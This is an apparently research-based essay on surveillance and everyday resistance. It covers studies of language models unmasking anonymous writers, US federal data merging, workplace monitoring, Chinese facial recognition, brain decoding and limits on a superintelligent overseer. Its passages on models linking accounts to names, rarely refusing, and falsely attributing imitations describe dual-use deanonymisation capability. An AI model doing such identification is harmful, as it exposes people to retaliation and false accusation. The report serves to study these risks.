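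The same model found the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Its success rate was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year and 2 per cent for those who had not posted there. Its stated confidence was also often a useful guide to whether an answer was correct. On texts from public sources, it gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were correct.

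The model used subject matter as well as style to identify people. In one published journal review, its clues were that the reviewer described themselves as a wellbeing researcher, held a specialist view about income and happiness, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Only a few people in the world fitted the first two.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, give a better idea of the risk to less well-known people. They tried to identify everyone in Anthropic's full set of 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and verified 43 matches. Because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best systems succeeded on about 48 per cent of these. But Wen and Li had chosen people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had web pages about their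 work, so the artificial interviews were probably much easier to trace than the real ones.

| Study | People the system had to identify | Share correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users with public LinkedIn links | 67% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 LinkedIn users, among 89,000 accounts | 55% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9,781 film fans on Reddit | 8.5% |
| Desai and colleagues | Writers of 15,136 conference reviews | 55% |
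| Desai and colleagues | Writers of 1,258 Reddit comments | 31% |
| Wen and Li | 822 people behind artificial interviews | 48% |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviewees | 3.4% |

*The LinkedIn and film results are at 90 per cent precision. The figure for artificial interviews is for the best system.*

These results show that a person's chance of staying anonymous depends heavily on how much they have put online. A quiet person with an ordinary job is still fairly safe from these methods, whereas an active member of a small professional community is not. But the low figure for real interviewees may rise, because Wen and Li's main search for them used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

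### Disguise, lies and refusals

People can try to disguise how they write. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, used a language model to rewrite blog posts and reviews without the writers' stylistic habits. This lowered authorship detection scores, which combine precision and recall, by 60 to 70 per cent. They also note that a transcript of a meeting or phone call can reveal a speaker's habits of phrasing even if software has disguised the voice.

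Desai and colleagues found that rewriting text gave uneven protection against newer models. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate in identifying the writers of a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41 to 15 per cent, but for Reddit comments it fell only from 17 to 10 per cent. The rewriting kept the content, so what people wrote about still helped to identify them. Deleting old posts does not help against models already trained on them.

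False details hid interviewees better than removing names did. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one system had traced and used software to black out the names of people, places and organisations. The systems' average success rate fell from 75 per cent to 62 per cent. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, it fell to 34 per cent. Families in Njombe had done something similar when they told the collector that a son had gone to Mbeya. But some models detected contradictions among the false details in the interviews, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

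Colonial subjects also relied on intermediaries who would not pass on what they knew. Some language models refuse requests to identify people, but in Desai and colleagues' main tests even the models that refused most often did so for fewer than 2 per cent of texts. Telling models to protect the interviewees' privacy worked better in Wen and Li's tests, where it cut the average rate of successful identification to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, that name had already appeared in its searches. A government could also run a model on its own computers, where no company could block its requests. Two of the five best systems in Wen and Li's main test used models that anyone can download.

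A government that relies on these methods can also blame the wrong person. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate particular Reddit users, then asked the same model who had written the imitations. The model knew 166 of the users well and could identify them from their real comments. It attributed at least one fake to 74 of them. Someone with a grudge could use such a fake to get a neighbour into trouble.

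### What governments were using in 2026

These results come from experiments, and governments seldom publish comparable figures about their own systems. The best-documented case is the merging of databases in the United States, because lawsuits have made some details public. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes three waves. First, a new body called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gained access to agencies' records. Agencies then shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and after that the government tried to use merged data to purge state voter rolls.

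An executive order of March 2025 directed agencies to break down the "information silos" that kept their records apart. Crump writes in *The government's massive data dragnet isn't about efficiency* that it also called for "unfettered access" to state data from federally funded programmes. The administration then sought records on people receiving food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The digital rights group EFF cites a report that by April 2025 DOGE had access to hundreds of pieces of personal information about people in the country, including tax and health records.

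ICE wanted this data largely to find people. The newsletter *Every Database Is an Immigration Database Now* reports that ICE asked the tax authority for 7.3 million taxpayers' addresses. The authority's acting chief lawyer refused the request after finding legal problems with it, and lost the job two days later. The health department has admitted giving ICE a "large and complex" set of Medicaid data, but has not confirmed whether it first removed the records of citizens and permanent residents, which were off limits.

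*AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) cites reporting by the news site 404 Media on ELITE, an app that the data company Palantir makes for ICE. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person, and scores how likely their listed address is to be current. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and was campaigning for a state privacy law, but the description of the app comes from 404 Media.

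Governments can also buy data they have not collected themselves. An April briefing by Unbreaking (2026) reports that ICE was using data from private brokers and from the agency that screens airline passengers. Cameras that read number plates also record where people drive. Epstein says that police in Massachusetts use them to track all drivers without a warrant, and that federal agencies often benefit when state and local forces expand their surveillance.

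Merging records did not make them accurate. The administration rebuilt SAVE, a database for checking citizenship and immigration status, so that officials could use it to check voters. The privacy group EPIC, which is challenging the change in court, says the overhaul caused officials to illegally remove citizens from the voter rolls, including naturalised citizens, but does not say how many. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that on 22 June a federal judge ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop centralising citizens' data for this purpose, and found that the changes to SAVE broke three laws.

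Much less is known about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report from November 2026, concentrates on Britain and relies on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. The British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years from 2025, some of which may go to AI. Privacy International infers that agencies can "likely" also analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships and predict their movements.

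Other accounts are warnings about the future. Ball imagines the FBI placing hundreds of AI-run personas in protesters' private chat groups, matching members to their purchases and online histories, and preparing mass arrests before anyone reaches the street. Ball calls this a near-future hypothetical but says all the technology for it already exists. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models "could be turned on Americans". These worries are reasonable, but they are not evidence that either agency has done such things.

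### What has become cheaper

Acts that leave a record have become much cheaper to detect. By the earlier estimate, a language model can read and judge documents for about a thirty-seventh of the cost of paying a person just to read them. But a family that hides two sacks of rice without mentioning it online leaves no text to read. To detect that, a government would still have to pay for cameras or scales and install them in the barn.

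Identifying the person behind an account has also become much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues say their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. If an investigator earning $40 an hour needed three hours per account, the agent would be 30 to 120 times cheaper. Running it on ten million accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million, which many governments could afford. If it did as well as it did on Hacker News, it would attach names to about 7.4 million accounts, and about 740,000 of those names would be wrong. On ordinary accounts, it would probably identify far fewer people.

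AI makes it easier to attempt to interpret what people say, but the accuracy of those interpretations is much less certain. Kommers and colleagues cite studies in which language models distinguished innocent uses of a phrase from coded ones meant for a particular audience. That could expose some of the double meanings that people use to speak safely in front of a ruler. But Lermen, Desai and their colleagues tested whether models could identify people and did not test whether they could tell a lie from a mistake. When the threshers in Sedaka sent word that they were sick, their message would have read the same if it had been true. To check such a message, a government would need other records, such as the senders' phone locations or their messages to each other.

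Whether enforcement has become easier depends on the punishment. Epstein argues that, with automated surveillance, the government is no longer limited by the size of its staff. That may be true of monitoring, and to some extent of penalties that officials can impose by changing a record, such as cancelling a visa or striking someone off the voter roll. Clavería used the same kind of power in the Philippines when he told officials to reject any petition that lacked an official surname. But ICE still needs officers to go to the address on the map and arrest someone, and language models have not made that noticeably easier.

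Even a powerful government may know exactly who is resisting and still be unable to make them comply. According to the watchdog group CREW, the Trump administration sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing to hand over their voter rolls. The states refused openly, so the administration knew who they were. Yet Unbreaking reported that, as of mid-April 2026, no unwilling state had been forced to hand over an unredacted roll.

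## Does everyday resistance survive under today's digital monitoring?

Unlike a state government that refuses to hand over its voter roll, an employee whose laptop reports every idle minute to a supervisor usually has no lawyers or courts on their side. Employees and the subjects of authoritarian governments are closer to the position of Scott's villagers, and many have now lived with dense digital monitoring for years.

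### Monitored workers

In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) studied how people resist surveillance at work. They analysed 200 Reddit posts, chosen at random from 783 relevant ones written between 2019 and 2022, and interviewed ten people in six countries. The interviewees included customer support staff, marketing coordinators and a bar owner. Six worked remotely and four had experience as managers. Between them they had worked under cameras, location tracking, and software that logged their keystrokes or took screenshots.

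Several kinds of quiet resistance survived. Some workers made the software register activity while they rested, and others took their breaks out of the cameras' view. A customer support worker in the United States sometimes told her employer that her webcam was broken. She had seen colleagues lose their jobs for refusing to turn theirs on, so she used the excuse sparingly.

Deliberately slow work survived too. A marketing coordinator in Japan noticed that if she finished early, her employer gave her more to do and then treated the higher output as normal. When she could not keep it up, her bonus would fall, so she worked below her capacity. The employer's software tracked what she did on her computer but did not show how fast she could have worked.

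Workers learned these habits from each other. A man in India who rated chatbot answers could be removed from his project if his productivity score fell below 85 per cent. He heard about this rule only from colleagues the company had already disciplined, and he never found out how the software calculated the score. A marketing coordinator in Mexico complained to colleagues in a WhatsApp group outside the company's systems, and they told her to accept the monitoring. After strangers on Reddit told her she deserved better, she went back to the group and urged the others to take breaks without feeling guilty. Such forums were a fairly safe place for workers to talk in 2022, but they are less safe now that AI can connect some accounts to names.

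Workers who complied also suffered. The coordinator in Mexico used to pause her timer whenever she went to the bathroom, which lengthened her working day and left her exhausted. Other workers went without water or toilet breaks to meet their targets. Resisting brought some relief but risked dismissal. People on Reddit most often recommended quitting, which ends the monitoring but also the wages.

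Employers could often punish people without proving anything. A manager can let a contract lapse, for example, without evidence that would satisfy a tribunal. One telephone interviewer for the Canadian government belonged to a union but worked on short contracts. After asking for extra breaks because of a disability, the interviewer was demoted, and the contract later ran out without renewal.

Some employers installed more detailed monitoring software. The chatbot rater's earlier system recorded only when he submitted each answer, so he could finish in two minutes and rest for another five. The company later adopted a program that also took screenshots. But more detailed monitoring did not always show employers what was happening, and it could cast suspicion on workers who were doing their jobs. One program recorded an English teacher as smiling for only 17 minutes of a 30-minute lesson,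 and counted reaching for a prop as a lack of eye contact. Another flagged the American customer support worker three times in one call for anger that she says she did not feel, which led supervisors to review more of her calls.

Sum and colleagues left out forums for single occupations, including one for delivery drivers. The earlier research they review found that gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, kept their own records to check whether platforms had underpaid them. Workers who did this risked losing access to the platform. Other researchers found that London bus drivers changed how they drove to avoid setting off alerts, so the monitoring at least partly worked.

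Truckers were more confrontational. *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023) cites research on the electronic devices that record how long, how fast and where truckers drive. Some truckers destroyed or jammed the devices, and some blocked traffic in protest. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024) describes a similar case from Hong Kong in 2019, when protesters pulled down "smart" lampposts that they feared could recognise their faces. Destroying a device gives little protection to a driver whose employer knows which truck's device has stopped working. A crowd is better protected, because the police have to work out who pulled the lamppost down.

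### Protest and arrests in China

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator who does not know which citizens oppose him. The dictator can spend money on welfare and public services for everyone, so that people with mild grievances do not join the committed opponents. If he can identify those opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore expected surveillance to increase arrests and reduce spending on the public.

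He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population databases with internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

The government built the system in stages, so Xu could compare places that already had it with places that did not. If security spending rose by 30 per cent in the first group and by 20 per cent in the second, Xu would attribute the difference of ten percentage points to surveillance. This assumes that spending would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups. Xu estimated that the first phase raised local security spending by between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent.

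Xu measured arrests using a list of political prisoners compiled from the reports of human rights groups. Counties that piloted the camera networks detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. Xu describes this as nearly a doubling, because the average county detained 0.13. The estimate falls to 0.04 in one version that leaves out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

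Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly where the police had the new system. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so the cost of policing does not fully explain it. If Xu is right, the government's ignorance had benefited even people who never resisted, because officials who could not tell who their enemies were had to keep everyone reasonably content.

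In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition prevents unrest. Comparing cities directly would be misleading because police buy more of the technology after unrest, so the cities with the most of it may be the most rebellious. To get around this problem, the researchers collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020, and worked out which local weather made such events more likely when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

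An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial-recognition AI, a fairly large difference between places, cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter. A spell of weather that would otherwise have produced four extra incidents would produce three. When police bought cameras along with the AI, the weather's effect fell by about half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments having both more technology and less unrest.

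The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, and its simplest version is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It also depends on what the news reported. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors had generally left local unrest alone, and found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. But social media is now heavily censored. Freedom House (2026), an American group that tracks dissent in China, found that two-thirds of 2,970 posts about protest published in late 2025 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had disappeared. If censors are most thorough in the cities with the best surveillance, some of the missing protests may have happened but gone unrecorded.

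A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached similar conclusions using data on 136,330 protests and a count of cameras in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protest within about 200 metres of the most closely watched places, but there were signs that it increased between 200 and 400 metres away, so some protesters seem to have moved nearby.

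However, everyday resisters usually try to avoid protest, and none of these studies counted unpaid fees or slow work. Governments could suppress demonstrations and still lose money to thousands of small evasions. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied routine compliance, which is closer to everyday resistance, using two pilot surveillance projects that coincided with national surveys. People complied more when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded, and reinforcing the surveillance could not sustain it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and revised their view of the risk. That would make sense if many of them had broken minor rules in front of a camera and nothing had happened.

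### Watching the go-betweens

The Chinese government still relies on people to act on what its cameras record. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) describes fieldwork among neighbourhood agents in Shaanxi province. The agents visit residents whom the government considers a threat, record who moves in and out, and settle complaints. Many neighbourhoods score their agents out of ten each month. An agent loses one point for failing to keep patrol records and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action.

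Guo found that both agents and cameras were associated with fewer protests, but only having more agents made a complaint less likely to turn into unrest. An agent who knows a family can promise to look into its problem or warn it about the consequences of going further, while a camera can only record the dispute.

These agents could be as unreliable as the bribed headman in Njombe. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that Chinese cities have dealt with this by requiring neighbourhood workers to carry location-tracking phones and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 government contracts to identify cities that monitored their own workers, and found that protests fell in those cities. The phone can show that an agent visited a building, but not whether he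 told the family to keep quiet or warned them that the police were coming.

Monitoring also limits the discretion of sympathetic managers. The Canadian telephone interviewer became a manager and disliked using surveillance to discipline people. But senior managers were using the same software to watch the new manager, who still had to report infractions. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns of a similar effect in politics, where surveillance makes it harder for protesters to win over people who work for the regime. Go-betweens who could safely overlook disobedience were one of the main protections colonial subjects had. Digital monitoring weakens that protection even when the ruler learns nothing new about the subjects themselves.

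### Russia and Xinjiang

The anthropologist Jeremy Morris finds plenty of petty non-compliance in provincial Russia. In *Not quite seeing like James C. Scott*, a 2024 blog post, he treats garages without official papers, for example, as a sign that the state has only partly penetrated people's lives. Officials meanwhile try to make people pay land-registry fees, metered water bills and fines for uncut grass. The sums are small, but to collect them the state needs the kind of records that Scott described.

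Resistance to the war in Ukraine has also continued. Morris mentions stickers, graffiti, ironic remarks in public, covert sabotage, and underground groups that help soldiers escape. Before the invasion he co-edited a book on Russian activism, and he reports that most of the activities it described have survived the war. The exception was the work of opposition politician Alexei Navalny's campaigners, who had organised openly against the government.

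Morris warns against romanticising any of this. He asks whether defiant talk leads to anything in practice, and draws on the anthropologist Susan Gal's criticism that Scott treated what people say in private as their authentic selves. A man who mocks the government among friends may be performing for them too. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and take silence about the war for support. Morris gives examples, not counts, so we cannot tell from them how many Russians gave up resisting. The examples also don't establish whether the garages survive because officials cannot find them. A garage is hard to hide, and local officials may have decided that registering them all is not worth the trouble.

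Evidence is thinnest for Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims in 2017. Guo's survey had too few respondents from there and other minority regions. Beraja and colleagues left out of their main analysis contracts issued by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 per cent of police contracts for AI in Xinjiang. Xu's list of political prisoners contains 4,531 usable records for the whole country from 2006 to 2017. Estimates of the number detained in Xinjiang run from the hundreds of thousands to more than a million, so such a list misses nearly all of them.

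A Uyghur family that kept a forbidden book would have good reason not to tell a visiting researcher. The scarcity of reported everyday resistance in Xinjiang could therefore reflect very effective repression, very careful hiding, or both. What Guo observed in Shaanxi may not hold in Xinjiang, where a minor suspicion can send someone to a camp.

### What stopped, what moved and what was left alone

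Monitoring ended some acts of resistance entirely. The chatbot rater could no longer rest unnoticed between answers once the new program arrived, and a Reddit user wrote that call centres had too many monitoring systems to escape. Open refusal was the least successful, as the colleagues who would not turn on their cameras found.

Other acts moved to places with less surveillance. Protesters avoided the most heavily watched streets, and workers took their complaints to private chat groups. People who quit often looked for an employer that monitored its staff less. Leaving in this way resembles the journeys of young men from French West Africa to the Gold Coast, and it works only while there is somewhere less closely watched to go.

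Employers also tolerated some resistance they could see. One factory worker's monitoring screen turned bright red after a ten-second pause. The worker eventually turned the screen to the back of the machine and carried on at a comfortable pace, confident that the company would not dismiss skilled operators who accepted low wages and made it a lot of money. The worker also said the company would immediately fire anyone who mentioned a union, so by this account it tolerated slow work but not organising.

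Continued protest in China is harder to interpret. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60 per cent more protests over unpaid wages than a year earlier, and linked the rise to a slowing economy. Tibetan Review (2026) cites a Sky News analysis that found a 48 per cent increase in protests of all kinds over the first eleven months of 2025. These figures are consistent with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, since there might have been even more protests without facial recognition. They are also not evidence that officials tolerate protest, because the authorities quickly put the incidents down.

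Some of these protests may be hard to prevent because nobody plans them. By July, Freedom House (2026) had documented at least 30 cases since 2024 in which a personal tragedy or injury brought hundreds of people together, usually to complain about how local officials had responded. Facial recognition seems to reduce protest largely by helping police find organisers in advance. It helps less when a crowd forms within hours of a death and has no organiser.

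### The resistance that researchers miss

People who resist successfully have reasons to keep quiet, and those crushed by an employer or government may no longer be around to interview. Researchers are most likely to meet the people in between, who got away with something and were willing to talk about it.

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees who secretly work slowly. The first company catches and dismisses 900 of them, and the second only 100. A researcher finds 50 people at each company who describe how they avoid detection. The two sets of interviews could be identical, even though 10 per cent of the resisters escaped detection at the first company and 90 per cent at the second.

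This affects how far we can rely on the workers' stories. Two of the people Sum and colleagues interviewed said that their employers had never caught them deceiving the monitoring software. Their accounts show that escaping detection was possible, but not how likely it was. Sum and colleagues also heard about failures, including dismissals. But their search terms and recruitment notices probably brought in people who disliked surveillance, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and university-educated. Domestic workers and carers were probably missing altogether.

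Arrest records have the opposite bias, because they contain only people who were caught. Xu found that by 2017 the camera counties were detaining no more political prisoners than the others. He suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but says his data cannot distinguish between the two. The other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then. The fall in arrests therefore doesn't show whether resistance had nearly ended or was much better hidden.

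A stronger study would follow a whole workforce from before the monitoring began, including everyone who left, and would measure output as well as ask people what they did. Even then, it could miss workers who had always worked slowly and whose employer never knew how much they could do.

### How far the evidence reaches

Even a perfect survey of today's workers would be weak evidence about resistance under a superintelligent overseer. Much of the software they got around measured signs of work, such as mouse movements, rather than the work itself. An AI that read everything an employee produced could detect that they had looked busy all morning but done no work. The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. The Reddit posts end in 2022, the records of unrest in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, and Xu's data end in 2017, before governments and employers could cheaply use language models to read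 what people wrote.

The resistance that survived also benefited from conditions that a superintelligence might remove. The factory needed its skilled operators, workers who hated one employer's software could look for another employer, and China's neighbourhood agents needed rest. A single overseer with its own machines would not necessarily need human labour, leave people anywhere to escape to, or rely on tired human agents to go door to door.

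The research helps distinguish watching people from controlling them. Cameras alone did little to reduce protest across Chinese cities, while police use of facial recognition did more. New surveillance made people more compliant, but the effect wore off. These results suggest that an overseer that watched everyone but seldom acted would not keep people obedient for long. They don't show that the same would be true of one that could respond to every violation. The factory operators also show that people can keep some control over their work while an employer watches, but only as long as the employer would lose something by replacing them.

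The marketing coordinator in Japan could work faster than she did, but her employer had no record of that. Even a complete log of her keystrokes would have shown only the pace she chose. To discover that she was holding back, the company would have needed to predict what she could do if she tried.

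## Could a superintelligence observe and predict everyone?

The marketing coordinator's employer could not tell how fast she was able to work, and a superintelligent overseer would face the same problem with everyone alive. It would have to collect data on what people do, then infer what they intend, what they can do and what they will do next. Some proposed limits on this come from physics or mathematics and would apply to any overseer, while others would only make total surveillance require more resources.

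### Places without sensors

A superintelligent overseer cannot make up for data that nobody collected. Suppose two neighbours leave their phones at home, walk into a field and agree to hide grain. The overseer might guess from their past behaviour that they had talked about it, but it could not recover their words if nothing recorded the sound. The same is true of anything people said before the sensors were installed, such as a plan a family discussed ten years earlier, which exists only in the memories of those who heard it.

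To record new conversations, the overseer could install microphones. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so putting one in every ten-metre square would take 1.5 trillion microphones. At a dollar each, they would cost a little over 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. Most of that land is empty, so attaching the microphones to people would be cheaper. Eight billion wearable recorders at $20 each would cost $160 billion. If compressed speech takes up two kilobytes a second, recording everyone around the clock would fill about 500 million terabytes a year, or $10 billion of disk space at $20 a terabyte.

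Making sense of the recordings would cost more. At Desai and colleagues' price of $27 for a model to judge 1,000 documents, reading transcripts of everything people say would cost roughly $210 per person a year, or $1.7 trillion for everyone, if each person speaks 16,000 words a day. This estimate leaves out batteries, repairs and replacements for recorders that people lose or smash. But it also assumes 2026 prices and an expensive model reading every word, when a cheaper model could pick out the passages worth a closer look. An overseer that controlled the world economy could afford to listen to nearly everything.

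People could take their recorders off, but two neighbours who went silent at the same hour would draw attention. They would be safer if gaps were common. If 5 per cent of recorders were broken or uncharged at any moment, 400 million people would be unrecorded, and two more would hardly stand out. The overseer could supply better batteries to reduce the gaps, or rearrange people's surroundings to make them easier to watch, as officials in Mozambique did when they moved the cotton fields beside the roads.

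In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning raises a different objection, based on Scott's account of know-how that people gain only through practice. Horning expects people to develop new local practices around AI systems, which are presumably too static and schematic to anticipate every contingency. This describes software that a company trains once and doesn't update, but an overseer that kept watching could learn a new practice soon after people invented it. It could learn from what people do even when they can't explain it, since a camera can record a carpenter making a joint even if she can't say how she judges it.

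### Reading thoughts

A camera can't see what the carpenter is thinking, but brain implants can already pick up some inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to the nerve disease ALS. Surgeons had placed small arrays of electrodes in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them while a computer tried to decode the words. The computer got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, tested on three people, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested on two.

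The researchers also looked for unprompted inner speech. One woman memorised sequences of three arrows, and the researchers could decode the directions from her brain activity more often than by chance. Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when participants thought about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish.

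Kunz and colleagues built a lock that kept the device off until the user silently said a password. In tests with one participant, it responded correctly 98.75 per cent of the time. The lock stops people from broadcasting their thoughts by accident, but an overseer that controlled the implant could remove it.

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, explain why the motor cortex gives only a limited view of thought. Its signals come at the end of the process of turning an idea into speech, and they are strongest when a person is trying to talk. Meaning arises earlier, in a network spread across the brain. Someone who speaks English and Chinese has much the same concept of a woman in both languages but needs different mouth movements to say the word. A decoder aimed at meaning could therefore pick up thoughts the person didn't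 intend to voice. So far such decoders capture only the gist, and research on them is much less advanced than research on motor decoders.

Reading the brain from outside the skull works less well. Suva, Sajin and colleagues (2026), in *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora*, used scalp electrodes to identify which of four commands a person was silently saying, and were right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Ten decoders did about equally well, which suggests that the weak signal and small datasets limited accuracy more than the software did. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports a stronger result from Meta researchers, who used a helmet-like magnetic scanner to reconstruct typed sentences with 29 per cent of the characters wrong. But the volunteers were actually typing, so anyone who could scan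 them could have learned more by recording their keystrokes.

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, describe a deeper obstacle, the lack of labelled data for training a decoder of spontaneous thoughts. Researchers would need brain recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment, and only a device that could already read thoughts could supply those labels. People can report a thought afterwards, but they can't time it to within a fraction of a second, and nobody can check whether they are telling the truth. Marquardt and colleagues trained their decoder on silent reading instead, because the screen shows which word the person is looking at. With 49 hours of recordings from one reader, the decoder identified words better than chance, and it was still improving as they added data.

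An overseer might partly avoid this circularity. Kunz and colleagues trained their decoder on sentences that people had been told to imagine, but it also picked up some counting that nobody had asked for. An overseer could also check its guesses against what people said or did a few seconds later. It couldn't check guesses that way about thoughts people never voiced or acted on, and nobody knows how well a decoder could read those thoughts.

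Giving everyone an implant would be a vast but finite project. A million surgical robots, each operating on ten people a day, would take 800 days to reach 8 billion people. If an overseer only wanted to find hidden grain, putting scales in barns would work better than implants.

### Predicting what people will do

Predictions fail when forecasters lack the right data, use it badly, or face an outcome that depends on chance. Better AI can help with the first two. Rinehart gives an example of poor method from 2021, when Meta's employees described their ability to detect comments expressing doubts about vaccines as "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". Language models that read many languages have since made such comments much easier to detect.

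It is harder to say how far chance limits predictions about a person's life. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child reached fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of survey answers about each of some 4,200 families, collected since the child's birth. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four facts about each family did almost as well.

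Those results show how little the methods of the time could predict from occasional surveys of a few thousand families, but not how much of what happened to those families was chance. A family might lose its home because of an argument with the landlord the week before, which a microphone would have recorded but the surveys did not.

Newer models predict behaviour in the laboratory better than psychologists' specialised models. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants left out of the training data, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. When the study's scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 64 per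 cent to the choice a person made, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also predicted choices well when researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a choice between two.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This matters to a psychologist who wants to explain people's choices. An overseer might be content to predict them, although understanding people's reasons helps with prediction when circumstances change, and no experiment has recorded how people live under a superintelligence. Centaur's training data also contained little about how individuals differ.

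Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study since updated with newer models. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. The researchers then asked a language model to answer other survey questions as each person would.

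| How the answer was predicted | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from basic demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Source: Park and colleagues.*

A predictor might do better than 79.5 per cent. Someone may answer differently after a quarrel or bad news, and an overseer that had heard the quarrel could allow for it.

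The model was worse at predicting how participants played games in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to cooperate with a partner who might cheat them. The interviews and surveys did not improve these predictions, which were no better than predicting the average choice for every player. The model overestimated how much people would try to maximise their own earnings. Yet participants mostly made similar choices two weeks later, so their behaviour was predictable in ways the simulations missed. A villager deciding whether to honour a boycott is in much the same position as a player deciding whether to trust a partner, so for now this is a serious gap. But the gap is in the method, and an overseer that had watched the villager deal with neighbours for years might close it.

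### Chaos

Physics sets some limits on prediction that better methods could not remove. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their example is the weather, which forecasters can predict a few days ahead but not beyond about ten. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives a simpler case. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows as large as the disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

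Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say it is still unclear how much chaos in the brain affects what people do. Habits could remain predictable even if passing thoughts were not, just as the average July temperature is easier to forecast than the weather on one day in July.

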